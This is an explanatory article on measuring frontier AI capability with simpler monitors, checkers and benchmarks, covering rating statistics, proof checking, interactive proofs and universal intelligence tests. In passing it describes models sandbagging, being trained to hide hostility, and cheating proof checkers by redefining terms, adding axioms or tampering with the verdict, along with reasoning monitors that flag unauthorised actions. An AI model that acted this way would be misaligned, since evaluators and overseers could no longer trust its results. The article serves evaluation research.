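# Using a simpler system to measure the capability of a more capable AI

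## What it means to hand the measurement to a simpler system

Capability measurement is the attempt to find out what an AI system can do on a stated range of tasks when it tries and has adequate tools and time. AI companies use the results to decide when a system needs stronger safeguards. For a long time people could do the measuring themselves, because they knew the answers to the questions they set. This becomes harder once a system solves problems its examiners cannot solve, using reasoning they cannot follow. One response is to hand some or all of the measurement of the more capable AI (the examined system) to a simpler system (the monitor), which people hope will be easier to check.

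Such measurement is needed most at capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets capability levels at which new safeguards are required. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. Very few people could do either, and nobody can tell from a model's internal numbers whether it can. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the company's model Astra at this level, making it the first model to reach it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed thresholds for the whole industry and conceded that models have become harder to monitor as they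 have grown more capable.

Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, made an early proposal of this kind. *Supervising AI Growth* (Davey, 2016) describes it as a less capable System 1 evaluating the decisions of a more capable System 2. System 1 makes up for its disadvantage by going through a lot of information quickly, while people keep a limited supervisory role. System 2 can later help people train a System 3. Stuart Armstrong's chain of AIs is a similar proposal. Christiano wanted to use the evaluations as training feedback, so that the stronger system would learn to do what people want. Measuring the stronger system's capability would be a different use, but it raises the same problem of how an evaluator can grade work that it could not have produced.

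### Which parts a monitor can take over

A measurement involves choosing tasks, administering them, scoring the answers and interpreting the score. *Enhancing the Design and Delivery of Assessment Systems* (Almond, Steinberg and Mislevy, 2002) divides educational testing in a similar way. One process picks the next task from a library, another presents it and records the response, a third evaluates the response, and a fourth combines the evaluations into a running estimate of ability. Computers or people can carry out any of these processes, but a human administrator still sets up the test. Before that, the designers start from the decision that the result will inform and work backwards to the tasks.

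A monitor can pick the next task, for instance a harder one after a success, and it can generate tasks by rule. But someone still has to decide that the tasks should concern software exploits rather than chess, and that success on them would be evidence about the danger in question.

Administering a test to an AI system takes judgment, because the score depends on elicitation, the work of getting the system to show its full capability through prompting, tools or further training. OpenAI's framework calls for testing with the most capable settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best available scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). In *Intelligence Testing*, an interview from the time of GPT-4, the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Schiefer called elicitation more an art than a science, and Schiefer noticed that he had to prompt different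 companies' models quite differently. A monitor that gives every system the same prompt will therefore underestimate some of them.

Scoring is the easiest part of a measurement to hand to a simpler system. If fixed rules are enough to recognise a correct solution, a program called a checker can apply them. Otherwise the simpler system may have to be a judge, a language model that reads the answers and grades them. Schiefer gave a very simple example of a checker. His team was deliberately training models to hide hostility from users, and to see whether the training had worked, they searched the model's private notes for the words "I hate you". The search was quick and its result was unambiguous, but it would have missed hostility expressed in other words, which the researchers would have had to find by grading the notes by hand.

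People still do most of the interpretation. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can decide that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask experts to investigate further. OpenAI is rewriting this framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The Astra assessment shows why the scores need interpretation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. A checker that records only whether an attack succeeded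 would have logged a pass without showing that these flaws were new.

Unlike expert investigation, perplexity is scored by arithmetic alone, and OpenAI now wants to base common thresholds on it, alongside other evaluations. The monitor runs the model over a text, notes the probability the model gave to each word (or piece of a word) that came next, and takes the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4; at one half it would be 2, and lower is better. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) links the proposal to an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki accepts that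 laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, since they come from the company's internal code. A perplexity of 2 does not by itself show whether a model can break into a server, and simpler scoring seems to leave more of that interpretation to whoever has to explain the score.

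### Four senses of "simpler"

"Simpler" can mean that the monitor is a shorter program, uses less computing power, scores lower on the same tasks, or is easier for people to understand. People discussing monitoring switch between these senses, but a monitor can be simpler in one sense and not in another.

A program that referees chess can score a game between the two strongest players in the world without error, even though it cannot play chess itself. It checks that each move is legal, detects checkmate and the various draws, and declares the result, but it has no way to evaluate whether one legal move is better than another. A competent programmer can write it in a few hundred lines, it runs on any computer, and another programmer can read it through in an afternoon.

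A small language model is simpler than a frontier model in three of the senses: it has fewer learned numbers, needs less computing power and gets lower scores. It is hardly easier to understand, because it still has millions or billions of learned numbers, and no one can read them to find out why it preferred one answer to another. It may also play chess badly, which would be enough to beat the referee program at the game, but it would be a much worse referee. A low score at a task therefore seems to be weak evidence of how well a system can grade that task.

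A short program can also need a lot of computing power. A program that plays chess by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game is short and easy to follow, and it would play perfectly if any computer could finish the calculation.

Christiano's "less capable" evaluator is simpler in that it scores lower on the task, though it may well use more computing power than the system it assesses. He gives the example of an amateur chess player who cannot judge a stronger player's move in a few minutes but can make sense of it after several hours of working through the alternatives. However, someone who wants to inspect the evaluator line by line needs it to be understandable, and a lower score does not make it easier to understand.

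### Rankings, bounds and alarms

A monitor might report a ranking, a lower bound, an upper bound, or an alarm at a threshold. These support very different conclusions.

Rankings of AI systems often rest on comparisons in pairs. At Anthropic, Bowman explained, contractors would see two responses, perhaps from an old and a new model, and pick the better one; the company turned the rates of preference into scores. The best-known method for doing such a conversion is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. If two players have ratings A and B, the first player's expected score per game (a win counts 1, a draw one half) is

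expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

Under the Elo system, a player rated 1,800 who meets one rated 1,600 has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. After the game, each player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores. With the usual multiplier of 20, the stronger player gains 20 × (1 − 0.76), or about 5 points, for a win and loses about 15 for a loss. The predictions depend only on differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change them. A rating therefore shows how a system compares with its opponents, but someone has to establish separately what it can do in the world.

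Item response theory treats the questions of a test as the opponents. It is a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together, from right and wrong answers. In its one-parameter form, a test-taker of ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)).

A system with ability θ = 1 has a probability of about 0.73 of answering an item of difficulty b = 0 correctly, and 0.27 for an item with b = 2. This is the Elo curve on another scale, where one unit of ability equals about 174 Elo points. A monitor can compare the scores of two systems that took different items, provided that the item difficulties are on a common scale.

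Both formulas fail when the examined system wins every time. Suppose a system wins all 20 of its decisive games against opponents rated 1,600. A player would need a rating of about 1,917 to have even a 5% chance of such a run, so it is reasonable to conclude that the system's rating is at least 1,917, but the results don't rule out 2,500 or 4,000. The same problem occurs on a written test at saturation, when the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. The best-fitting estimate of θ is then infinite.

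*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tried to get useful information from saturated tests. It gave automated judges only transcripts in which models had solved easy items correctly, and tested whether how the models solved them predicted their ability on harder items, as measured by item response theory. Comparing transcripts in pairs, and calibrating the comparisons on models from the previous half-year, cut the prediction error to about a fifth of the error from assigning every new model the average ability of the old ones. But judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. A monitor calibrated on past systems can fail when a new kind of system arrives, and underestimating the new system's ability is worse than overestimating it.

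A lower bound shows that a system can do at least this much. One verified success is enough to establish it, such as Astra breaking out of a hardened browser once. An upper bound shows that a system can do no more than this. It has to hold for every prompt, tool and method of further training that anyone might try, so repeated failures do not establish it. When Bowman was asked how confident he would be that a capability was absent after his team had tried hard to elicit it, he replied, "Not very." OpenAI's framework treats any single round of elicitation as only a lower bound. Both positions hold even if the system does its best and is not sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

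An alarm turns a lower or upper bound on a system's capability into a yes or no, and the choice of bound determines which errors the alarm can make. Suppose the threshold is a rating of 2,000. An alarm that rings when the lower bound passes 2,000 will never ring falsely as long as the scoring is sound. But for the system with 20 straight wins, the lower bound is 1,917, so the alarm stays silent even though the true rating may be far higher. People who rely on the alarm will take silence to mean that the system is below the threshold, and only an upper bound can support that conclusion. An alarm that must never miss a system above the threshold therefore has to ring by default and stop only when someone has shown that the system cannot reach 2,000.

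OpenAI used an alarm of this second kind on Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) said only that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level. On that basis, OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work with the model that did not meet the new requirements. Positive evidence that Astra had crossed the threshold followed on 1 September. Such an alarm also goes off for systems nowhere near the threshold whenever nobody can produce the upper bound, and it can't distinguish between systems if it always goes off.

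The framework itself is less strict in the ordinary case. When a model stays under the indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the dangerous capability, which treats a lower bound as an upper bound. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account, and one natural way to do so is to add a safety margin by setting the test threshold well below the real one. This helps if the gap between what a test reveals and what the system could do is known to be smaller than the margin, but anyone who knows the gap's maximum size already has an upper bound on the system's capability.

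### Ability and safety

Simple monitors have better prospects of measuring what a system can do than of judging whether its actions are safe. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) gave a reason in an appendix to *Truthful AI*. Natural language is a small and structured part of everything an AI system might do, and it has to remain intelligible to people. Simple tools can pick statements out of a system's output, sort them by topic and check some of them against reference works. This would catch many severe violations of truthfulness, though it would not settle whether the system is truthful. Actions don't have to be intelligible, so a system that runs a city's power grid or steers a swarm of drones may adopt policies that no person understands. They argued that recognising danger in such policies would often require a second sophisticated system.

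This is an argument, not an experimental result, and the simple tools of 2021 were much weaker than today's. OpenAI now partly avoids the problem with automated monitors that read Astra's written reasoning as well as its actions and interrupt what looks unauthorised. This turns much of the problem back into one of interpreting language. The company admits that the monitors sometimes stop legitimate work and says they cannot replace good alignment, meaning a model that does not attempt unauthorised actions in the first place. The monitors also depend on the reasoning staying readable and honest.

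An examiner who only measures capability has an advantage over one who judges safety, because they can pick the tasks. For the power grid, they can specify a simulated city and a pattern of demand, then count the blackouts. An examiner who judges safety must assess whatever decisions the system makes, including their effects on things that nobody thought to count. Picking the tasks helps establish a lower bound on capability, but it helps little with an upper bound, which, like a safety claim, covers situations that no one has tried. Bowman made the corresponding point about alignment, that testers would have to put a model through an effectively unlimited number of situations to be confident.

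People have nonetheless used upper bounds on capability to argue that models are safe. Schiefer recalled an audit in which the models at the time had trouble completing five steps in a row, and he took this as evidence, though not conclusive, that they could not carry out a complicated deception. By September 2026, Astra was combining several newly found flaws into a single attack on a hardened operating system.

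## Tasks that are hard to solve and easy to check

The best argument for using a simple system to measure a more capable one is that some tasks are hard to solve but easy to check. Someone who has no idea how to finish a sudoku can still confirm in a minute that a finished grid is correct. The argument assumes that a simple program can check answers to some tasks that it couldn't solve, that someone can grade those tasks by difficulty, and that success on them indicates a capability people care about. If so, the program can set harder and harder tasks, check the answers, and report the hardest level at which the examined system succeeded. That level is a lower bound on the system's capability, however far the system is ahead of the program, and nobody needs to understand how the system works to find it.

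### Factoring large numbers

A program can pick two large prime numbers at random, multiply them, and give the product to the examined system to factor. The program never has to factor anything, because it chose the primes. Even without them, it could check an answer with one multiplication. Factoring 3,599 by hand takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 59 × 61 = 3,599.

The difficulty is also easy to adjust by changing the length of the number, at least with today's methods. In 2020, Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored a 250-digit number of this kind using about 2,700 core-years of computing (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). By the standard formula for their method's running time, another 50 digits would multiply the work by roughly a hundred. The program can also keep setting new tasks, because there are more than 10^122 primes with 125 digits, too many for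 any system to have memorised the answers.

However, the difficulty scale depends on the best method people know. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a system that discovered a fast method might find a 600-digit number only slightly harder to factor than a 250-digit one. The scale would then stop working for the systems people most want to measure.

Success is also hard to interpret. A system that factors a 250-digit number may just have a big computer and a copy of the published software. Factoring 617-digit numbers would be alarming in itself, because whoever can do it can break the protection on much of the internet's traffic. But a failure shows almost nothing about other skills. There may be no fast way to factor such numbers, in which case even a system that could break into most servers by other routes would fail the test.

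### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematical proofs are a much broader class of such tasks than factoring. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the author spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules. No person has to read the proof, which is sometimes too long for anyone to read. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an OpenAI model's solution to a well-known geometry problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

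Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses Lean to test models on problems that no one has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the test, in which a model must prove or disprove 68 conjectures from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the four other models resolved none.

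The checker has to work even when the model tries to cheat. A submission could prove a statement that only resembles the conjecture, redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, assume the result as an axiom, or run code that interferes with the verdict. The checking program therefore compares the statement and all its definitions with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and replays the whole proof through the kernel on a separate, isolated machine. The verdict still depends on the kernel, the checking program and its isolation, and verifying those is a separate problem.

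Lean also doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. When OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August, a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Adamczewski and Bloom give an example from an earlier project, in which an AI agent worked on an Erdős conjecture about "density", a word with several technical meanings. The agent disproved the conjecture under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. A proof checker would correctly accept both proofs, but someone who saw only one of the results could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the original problem.

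A valid proof doesn't show how the system arrived at it. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and released a Lean proof for outsiders to check. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026), as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours while researchers passed key ideas between teams. If the proof is right, it establishes a lower bound on what the agents and researchers can do together, but it doesn't show how much a single agent could do alone.

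Companies also tend to announce successes without saying how many attempts failed. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success, but gives no number. Unreported failures don't weaken a lower bound on capability, but they distort success rates and comparisons between models. This is a good reason to fix the tasks and the budget in advance, as Epoch's test does.

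### Ranking chess engines

Ranking chess engines doesn't require an answer key. A referee program can rank engines that would beat any human, because the engines play each other and the difficulty comes from their opponents. The main drawback is the number of games required.

Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, used chess to show how slow such measurement can be. Citing a chess programmer, he wrote that it takes more than 10,000 games to confirm a 1% improvement with high confidence, and he illustrated this with a result of 5,050 wins to 4,950 losses. But 10,000 games are not nearly enough for such a small difference. If two engines are equally strong and every game is decisive, the share of wins after n games has a standard error of

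√(0.25 / n),

which is 0.005 for 10,000 games. A score of 50.5% is therefore only one standard error away from equality. Two identical engines would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

For 95% confidence, the score has to lie 1.96 standard errors from one half, so the number of games must be

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.005² ≈ 38,400.

Even this assumes that the engine scores exactly 50.5% in the match. An engine whose true expected score is 50.5% would do worse than that about half the time, and giving it an 80% chance of passing the test takes about 78,000 games. Draws lower the number of games needed because they reduce random variation. If half the games were draws and the score was still 50.5%, about 19,000 games would be enough for 95% confidence.

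A score of 50.5% corresponds to an advantage of only about 3.5 Elo points (400 × log₁₀(0.505 / 0.495)). A 200-point advantage gives an expected score of 76%, which is statistically significant after only about 14 decisive games. Detecting large jumps in capability would therefore not require tens of thousands of games, although tracking small improvements between versions might.

A bigger objection is that Elo ratings are only relative. Two identical copies of a system will score 50% against each other on average whether they are beginners or world champions, so Turchin's suggestion of letting a very strong system compete against copies of itself would not show how strong it is. An older version is a more useful opponent, as is a copy with a handicap, which Turchin also mentioned. If an engine can still win with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, the result gives the referee a measurement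 that an undefeated record would not.

These methods can extend the scale well beyond human players only if strength against one opponent carries over to others, which isn't always the case. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a system that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Their program eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, yet it lost to human amateurs. No single scale of strength can fit these results. Turchin made a related complaint that averages can hide the difference between a system that reliably solves moderately hard problems and one that usually solves harder problems but occasionally fails badly. A referee could report each opponent and each kind of failure separately, but this would take more games and would no longer produce a single number.

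### Interactive proofs

A proof checker reads the whole proof, but some true statements seem to have no proof short enough to read. For instance, a proof that White can force a win from some chess position may have to answer every possible defence, and there can be more defences than any computer could store. In the 1980s, computer scientists found that a weak checker can do much better if it can ask a stronger party random questions. They called the checker the verifier and the stronger party the prover.

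Suppose a completely colour-blind woman has two pens that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She puts the pens behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped. He can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but has to guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so if he answers correctly in all 20 rounds, she can be confident that the colours differ.

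The same idea works for calculations. Suppose the prover claims to know how many combinations of values make a logical formula true. With 100 variables, each either true or false, there are about 10^30 combinations, far too many for the verifier to try. A method from around 1990 gets round this by rewriting the formula as ordinary algebra. Take the very small formula "x or y", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

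g(x, y) = x + y − xy

equals 1 if at least one of the two is true, and 0 otherwise. Adding up its values over all four combinations gives 3, so there are three ways to make the formula true. To check the prover's claim of 3 without adding up all four values, the verifier proceeds as follows:

1. It asks the prover for the sum over y only, g(x, 0) + g(x, 1), as a formula in x. The correct reply is x + 1.
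2. It puts in x = 0 and x = 1, which gives 1 and 2. These add up to 3, as claimed.
3. It picks a random value for x between 0 and 100, say 5. The prover's formula gives 6, so the prover now has to defend the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6.
4. It asks for g(5, y) as a formula in y. The correct reply is 5 − 4y, which gives 5 and 1 for y = 0 and y = 1, and these do add up to 6.
5. It picks a random value for y, say 7. The prover's formula gives −23. The verifier calculates g(5, 7) for itself, also gets −23, and accepts.

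Suppose the prover falsely claims that the total is 4. It has to send a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 2x + 1. This line differs from the correct one, so the two cross at most once. At the random value x = 5, the false formula gives 11 but the true value is 6, so the prover has to defend another false claim, and the same thing happens in the next round. At the end, the verifier does one calculation itself and finds the mismatch. The prover can avoid detection only if a random value falls where the false and true lines cross, which has a probability of less than 2% here. Choosing from a much larger range makes this probability negligible. For a formula with 100 variables, the verifier needs 100 such rounds instead of 10^30 calculations.

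Adi Shamir showed how far such methods can go when he proved in 1990 that two classes of yes-or-no questions are the same, a result written IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions on which a verifier with random numbers and a modest amount of time (growing as a fixed power of the length of the question) can be convinced of every correct "yes". PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether White can force a win within a reasonable number of moves on a chessboard of any size. An ordinary computer could therefore, in principle, become convinced that a position is won without being able to play well itself.

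An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover, however intelligent or dishonest, can convince it of a false one except with a tiny probability. This guarantee holds only if the prover cannot predict the random numbers and the verifier carries out its steps correctly. The theorem also allows the prover unlimited computing power, which a real AI system does not have. An AI system could be right about a chess position but unable to do the enormous calculations needed to prove it, so failing to convince the verifier shows little about the system.

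The most restrictive assumption is that the question must be mathematically precise. The theorem covers "Does any prompt of up to 1,000 words make this exact model write a file that this exact checker accepts?" but not "Can this model run a power grid safely?" Because negating a yes-or-no question in PSPACE gives another question in PSPACE, a prover could in principle also establish that no such prompt exists, which would be an upper bound on the model's capability. But the prover would have to account for every possible prompt, and nobody knows how to do that for a large model. The bound also wouldn't apply to the model after further training or with new tools.

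### How much of what matters is easy to check

This approach is limited because easily checked tasks are only a small part of what people care about, even within mathematics. Some tests use open problems whose solution is an object that a program can check directly, such as a graph with certain properties. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems instead require a proof of a general statement. Some of these tasks may also be impossible because no suitable object exists, and the designers of one such test estimate that 10–40% of its tasks are. Using Lean to check proofs makes many more problems usable, but this only tests whether a model can settle a question that someone else has posed, and finding the right question is the harder part of much research mathematics.

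Success on checkable tasks also carries over unevenly to other work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version but scored 164 on the software version, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Claude models in general do better at software and worse at mathematics than their overall scores suggest. Ranking these models only by their mathematics scores would give the wrong order for software, even though software also has plenty of checkable tasks.

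Tasks that are easy to check cover a narrow range of capabilities, but that range can include some that people fear. A program can record whether an attack on a test server succeeded, just as it can check a multiplication. Such a test measures the dangerous skill directly, so evaluators don't have to infer it from skill at mathematics. This approach requires a clear criterion for success, so it works much less well for political persuasion or long-term planning, where the monitor may have to be a judge that reads the answers.

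### Memorised answers

A model may recall a correct answer instead of working it out. A program that generates its own tasks, like the factoring program, avoids this problem. Tests written by people are more prone to it because their questions and answers can end up in a model's training data.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of several hundred difficult mathematics problems with known answers, can be used to look for memorisation. OpenAI paid for the collection and has access to many of the problems and solutions, while Epoch holds back the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compared the two groups. On Tier 4, the hardest level, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems the company could see and 55% of the 20 it could not. On the easier levels, the model solved 52% of the shared problems and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant,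 so there is no clear sign of memorisation, but a test with so few problems would miss a moderate effect.

Open problems offer better protection because there is no solution to memorise until somebody finds one. Once somebody does, the examiner can drop the problem for every model trained afterwards and compare the models on the rest, but this shrinks the test as systems improve.

A model can also reach the right answer by a shortcut. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last unsolved problem in Tier 4, said that AI systems had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. FrontierMath's checker could not have distinguished these approaches. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a model submits a short program that returns its answer and gets one point if the answer is correct. A Lean proof at least has to justify every step.

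### When the graded tasks run out

Tasks of known difficulty tend to run out just above the best performance anyone has seen. Turchin predicted this, reasoning that someone has already solved most of them, so a system that surpasses people will move on to problems whose difficulty nobody knows.

Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the original 50 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, often spending weeks on each, and Epoch warned that AI might not solve some of them for decades. The best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private, and had solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, according to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

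The answer key was also much less reliable than Epoch AI had thought. By Epoch's count, an early check of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In June 2026, after OpenAI reported more errors than expected, Epoch corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%), using two AI models to flag suspicious problems and mathematicians to review them. In another case, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that a faulty grading program had denied several OpenAI models credit for a correct answer. Errors like these lead a simple checker to keep marking correct answers wrong until someone notices, and they make up a growing share of the remaining failures as models approach the top of a test.

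Harder problems are available, but the jump in difficulty can be too large. Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős problems. The four models that scored zero on the Erdős problems may differ greatly in ability, but the test cannot rank them. In item response theory, the information an item provides about a test-taker is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of success. An item that a system solves half the time therefore provides about 25 times as much information as one it solves 99% or 1% of the time. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* found this problem in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems won gold medals. The five problems they solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was far harder than anything AI had solved.

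No one knows in advance how hard an open problem is. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose the 68 conjectures based on his own judgement of their difficulty and interest. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra resolved one of them in all six tries, once for only $47, and two others in just one try out of three. It resolved five conjectures in total, for more than $220,000 in computing, so the original score of two was partly due to the budget.

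Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) offers a more hopeful option, which is to keep easy grading but drop the requirement that human experts do better than the AI. Optimisation tasks suit this well because they have no fixed maximum score and are easy to measure. A simple monitor can time a program to check whether a model has made it faster, even if no person could have done so. But the timings don't show how much ability a further 10% of speed requires, or whether a model has stopped improving because it reached its own limit or the limit of what is possible.

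Long tasks are in especially short supply. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, and it needs enough failures to see where the success rate falls. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, succeeded on more than 80% of the tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that its estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval that extended up to 60 hours. METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

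More long tasks would narrow the interval, but they are expensive to add because METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. If three people each attempted 100 tasks of 60 hours, they would work 18,000 hours in total, about nine years of full-time work for one person. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks that Epoch and METR built together. A program can score such tasks cheaply, but someone still has to establish how long they would take a person.

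## Intelligence tests that an algorithm can run

METR can only grade a task's difficulty by having people attempt it. Since the late 1990s, a small group of researchers has tried to calculate difficulty from the task's description instead. A simple program could then generate tasks, sort them by difficulty, administer them and score them, without anyone having solved them first. The researchers wanted tests that would work for any person, animal or machine, so they also had to define intelligence without reference to people.

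Ordinary IQ tests don't transfer to machines. An IQ is a position within a population, and Legg and Hutter noted in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that the population of machines keeps changing and that some machines may outperform others by orders of magnitude. Programs can also do well on IQ tests without being able to do much else. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) recounts that some simple programs Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003 to take such tests scored about as well as people.

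### A sum over every possible environment

Legg and Hutter summarized well-known informal definitions of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that takes turns exchanging signals with the system being tested. It sends an observation and a reward (a number for how well the system is doing), the system replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, the system guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar if it is right. It should always guess one head if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good player will notice after a while and change its guess.

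They chose rewards because an examiner can't count on a machine understanding instructions, just as nobody can explain a task to a rat. But a low score may mean either that the system couldn't do the task or that it never worked out what the task was.

Their measure adds up a system's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

- π is the examined system, described only by how it acts after each possible history.
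- μ is one environment, described by the probability of each observation and reward after each possible history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the system can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen "reference machine" (in effect, a programming language).
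- Υ(π) is the system's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Some weighting like this is needed because there are infinitely many environments, and Legg and Hutter favoured simple ones to reward the use of Occam's razor. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

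Suppose that only three environments existed, with complexities made up to keep the numbers small:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Simple learner | Chess program | Perfect player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two buttons always pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Switching buttons each time pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning at chess pays | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
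| **Υ** | | | **0.288** | **0.001** | **0.376** |

The simple learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.5/8 + 0, or about 0.288, easily beating the chess program, as Legg and Hutter intended. *Universal Intelligence* ranks IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a program that just remembers which actions have paid off, because Deep Blue can't exploit even the simplest patterns outside chess.

Because of the same weighting, a system could acquire a difficult and dangerous skill with almost no effect on its score, even though examiners of advanced AI most need to detect such skills. If the learner improved from 0.90 to 0.91 on the first task, its score would rise by 0.0025, more than twice what it would gain by learning to win at chess.

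Nobody can compute the sum, because it has infinitely many terms, each interaction can go on forever, and no program can calculate K. If a program could calculate K, someone could use it to write a short program that goes through the environments in order and outputs the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But this short program would itself be a description of that environment, so the environment's complexity would be far below a million bits, which is a contradiction. An examiner who finds a short program for an environment knows that the environment's complexity is at most that program's length, but generally can't rule out a shorter program. Legg and Hutter accepted that their measure can't be computed, since they were proposing a definition and left practical tests for later.

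### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe set out to design such a test in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010). They argued that drawing environments at random and limiting the length of each interaction would not be enough. Most of the sampled tasks would be trivial, because by their estimate the 16 or so environments with complexities of up to 4 bits carry about 95% of the weight. Many environments would also reveal nothing, because they give the same reward whatever the system does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore imposed three conditions.

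The test uses a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate. An environment's complexity is the length of its program plus the logarithm of the longest time it takes to respond, using the program that makes this total smallest. With logarithms to base 2, a 20-bit program that needs at most 1,024 steps per response would count as 30. Each environment must also be "reward-sensitive", which means that the system being tested can never get into a position where its actions no longer affect its rewards. Finally, each environment must be "balanced", which means that rewards run from −1 to 1 and a system that acts at random gets an average of 0.

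One of their examples is a 9 × 9 grid on which two objects, Good and Evil, move in repeating patterns. The system's reward at each step is

1 / (distance to Good + 1) − 1 / (distance to Evil + 1).

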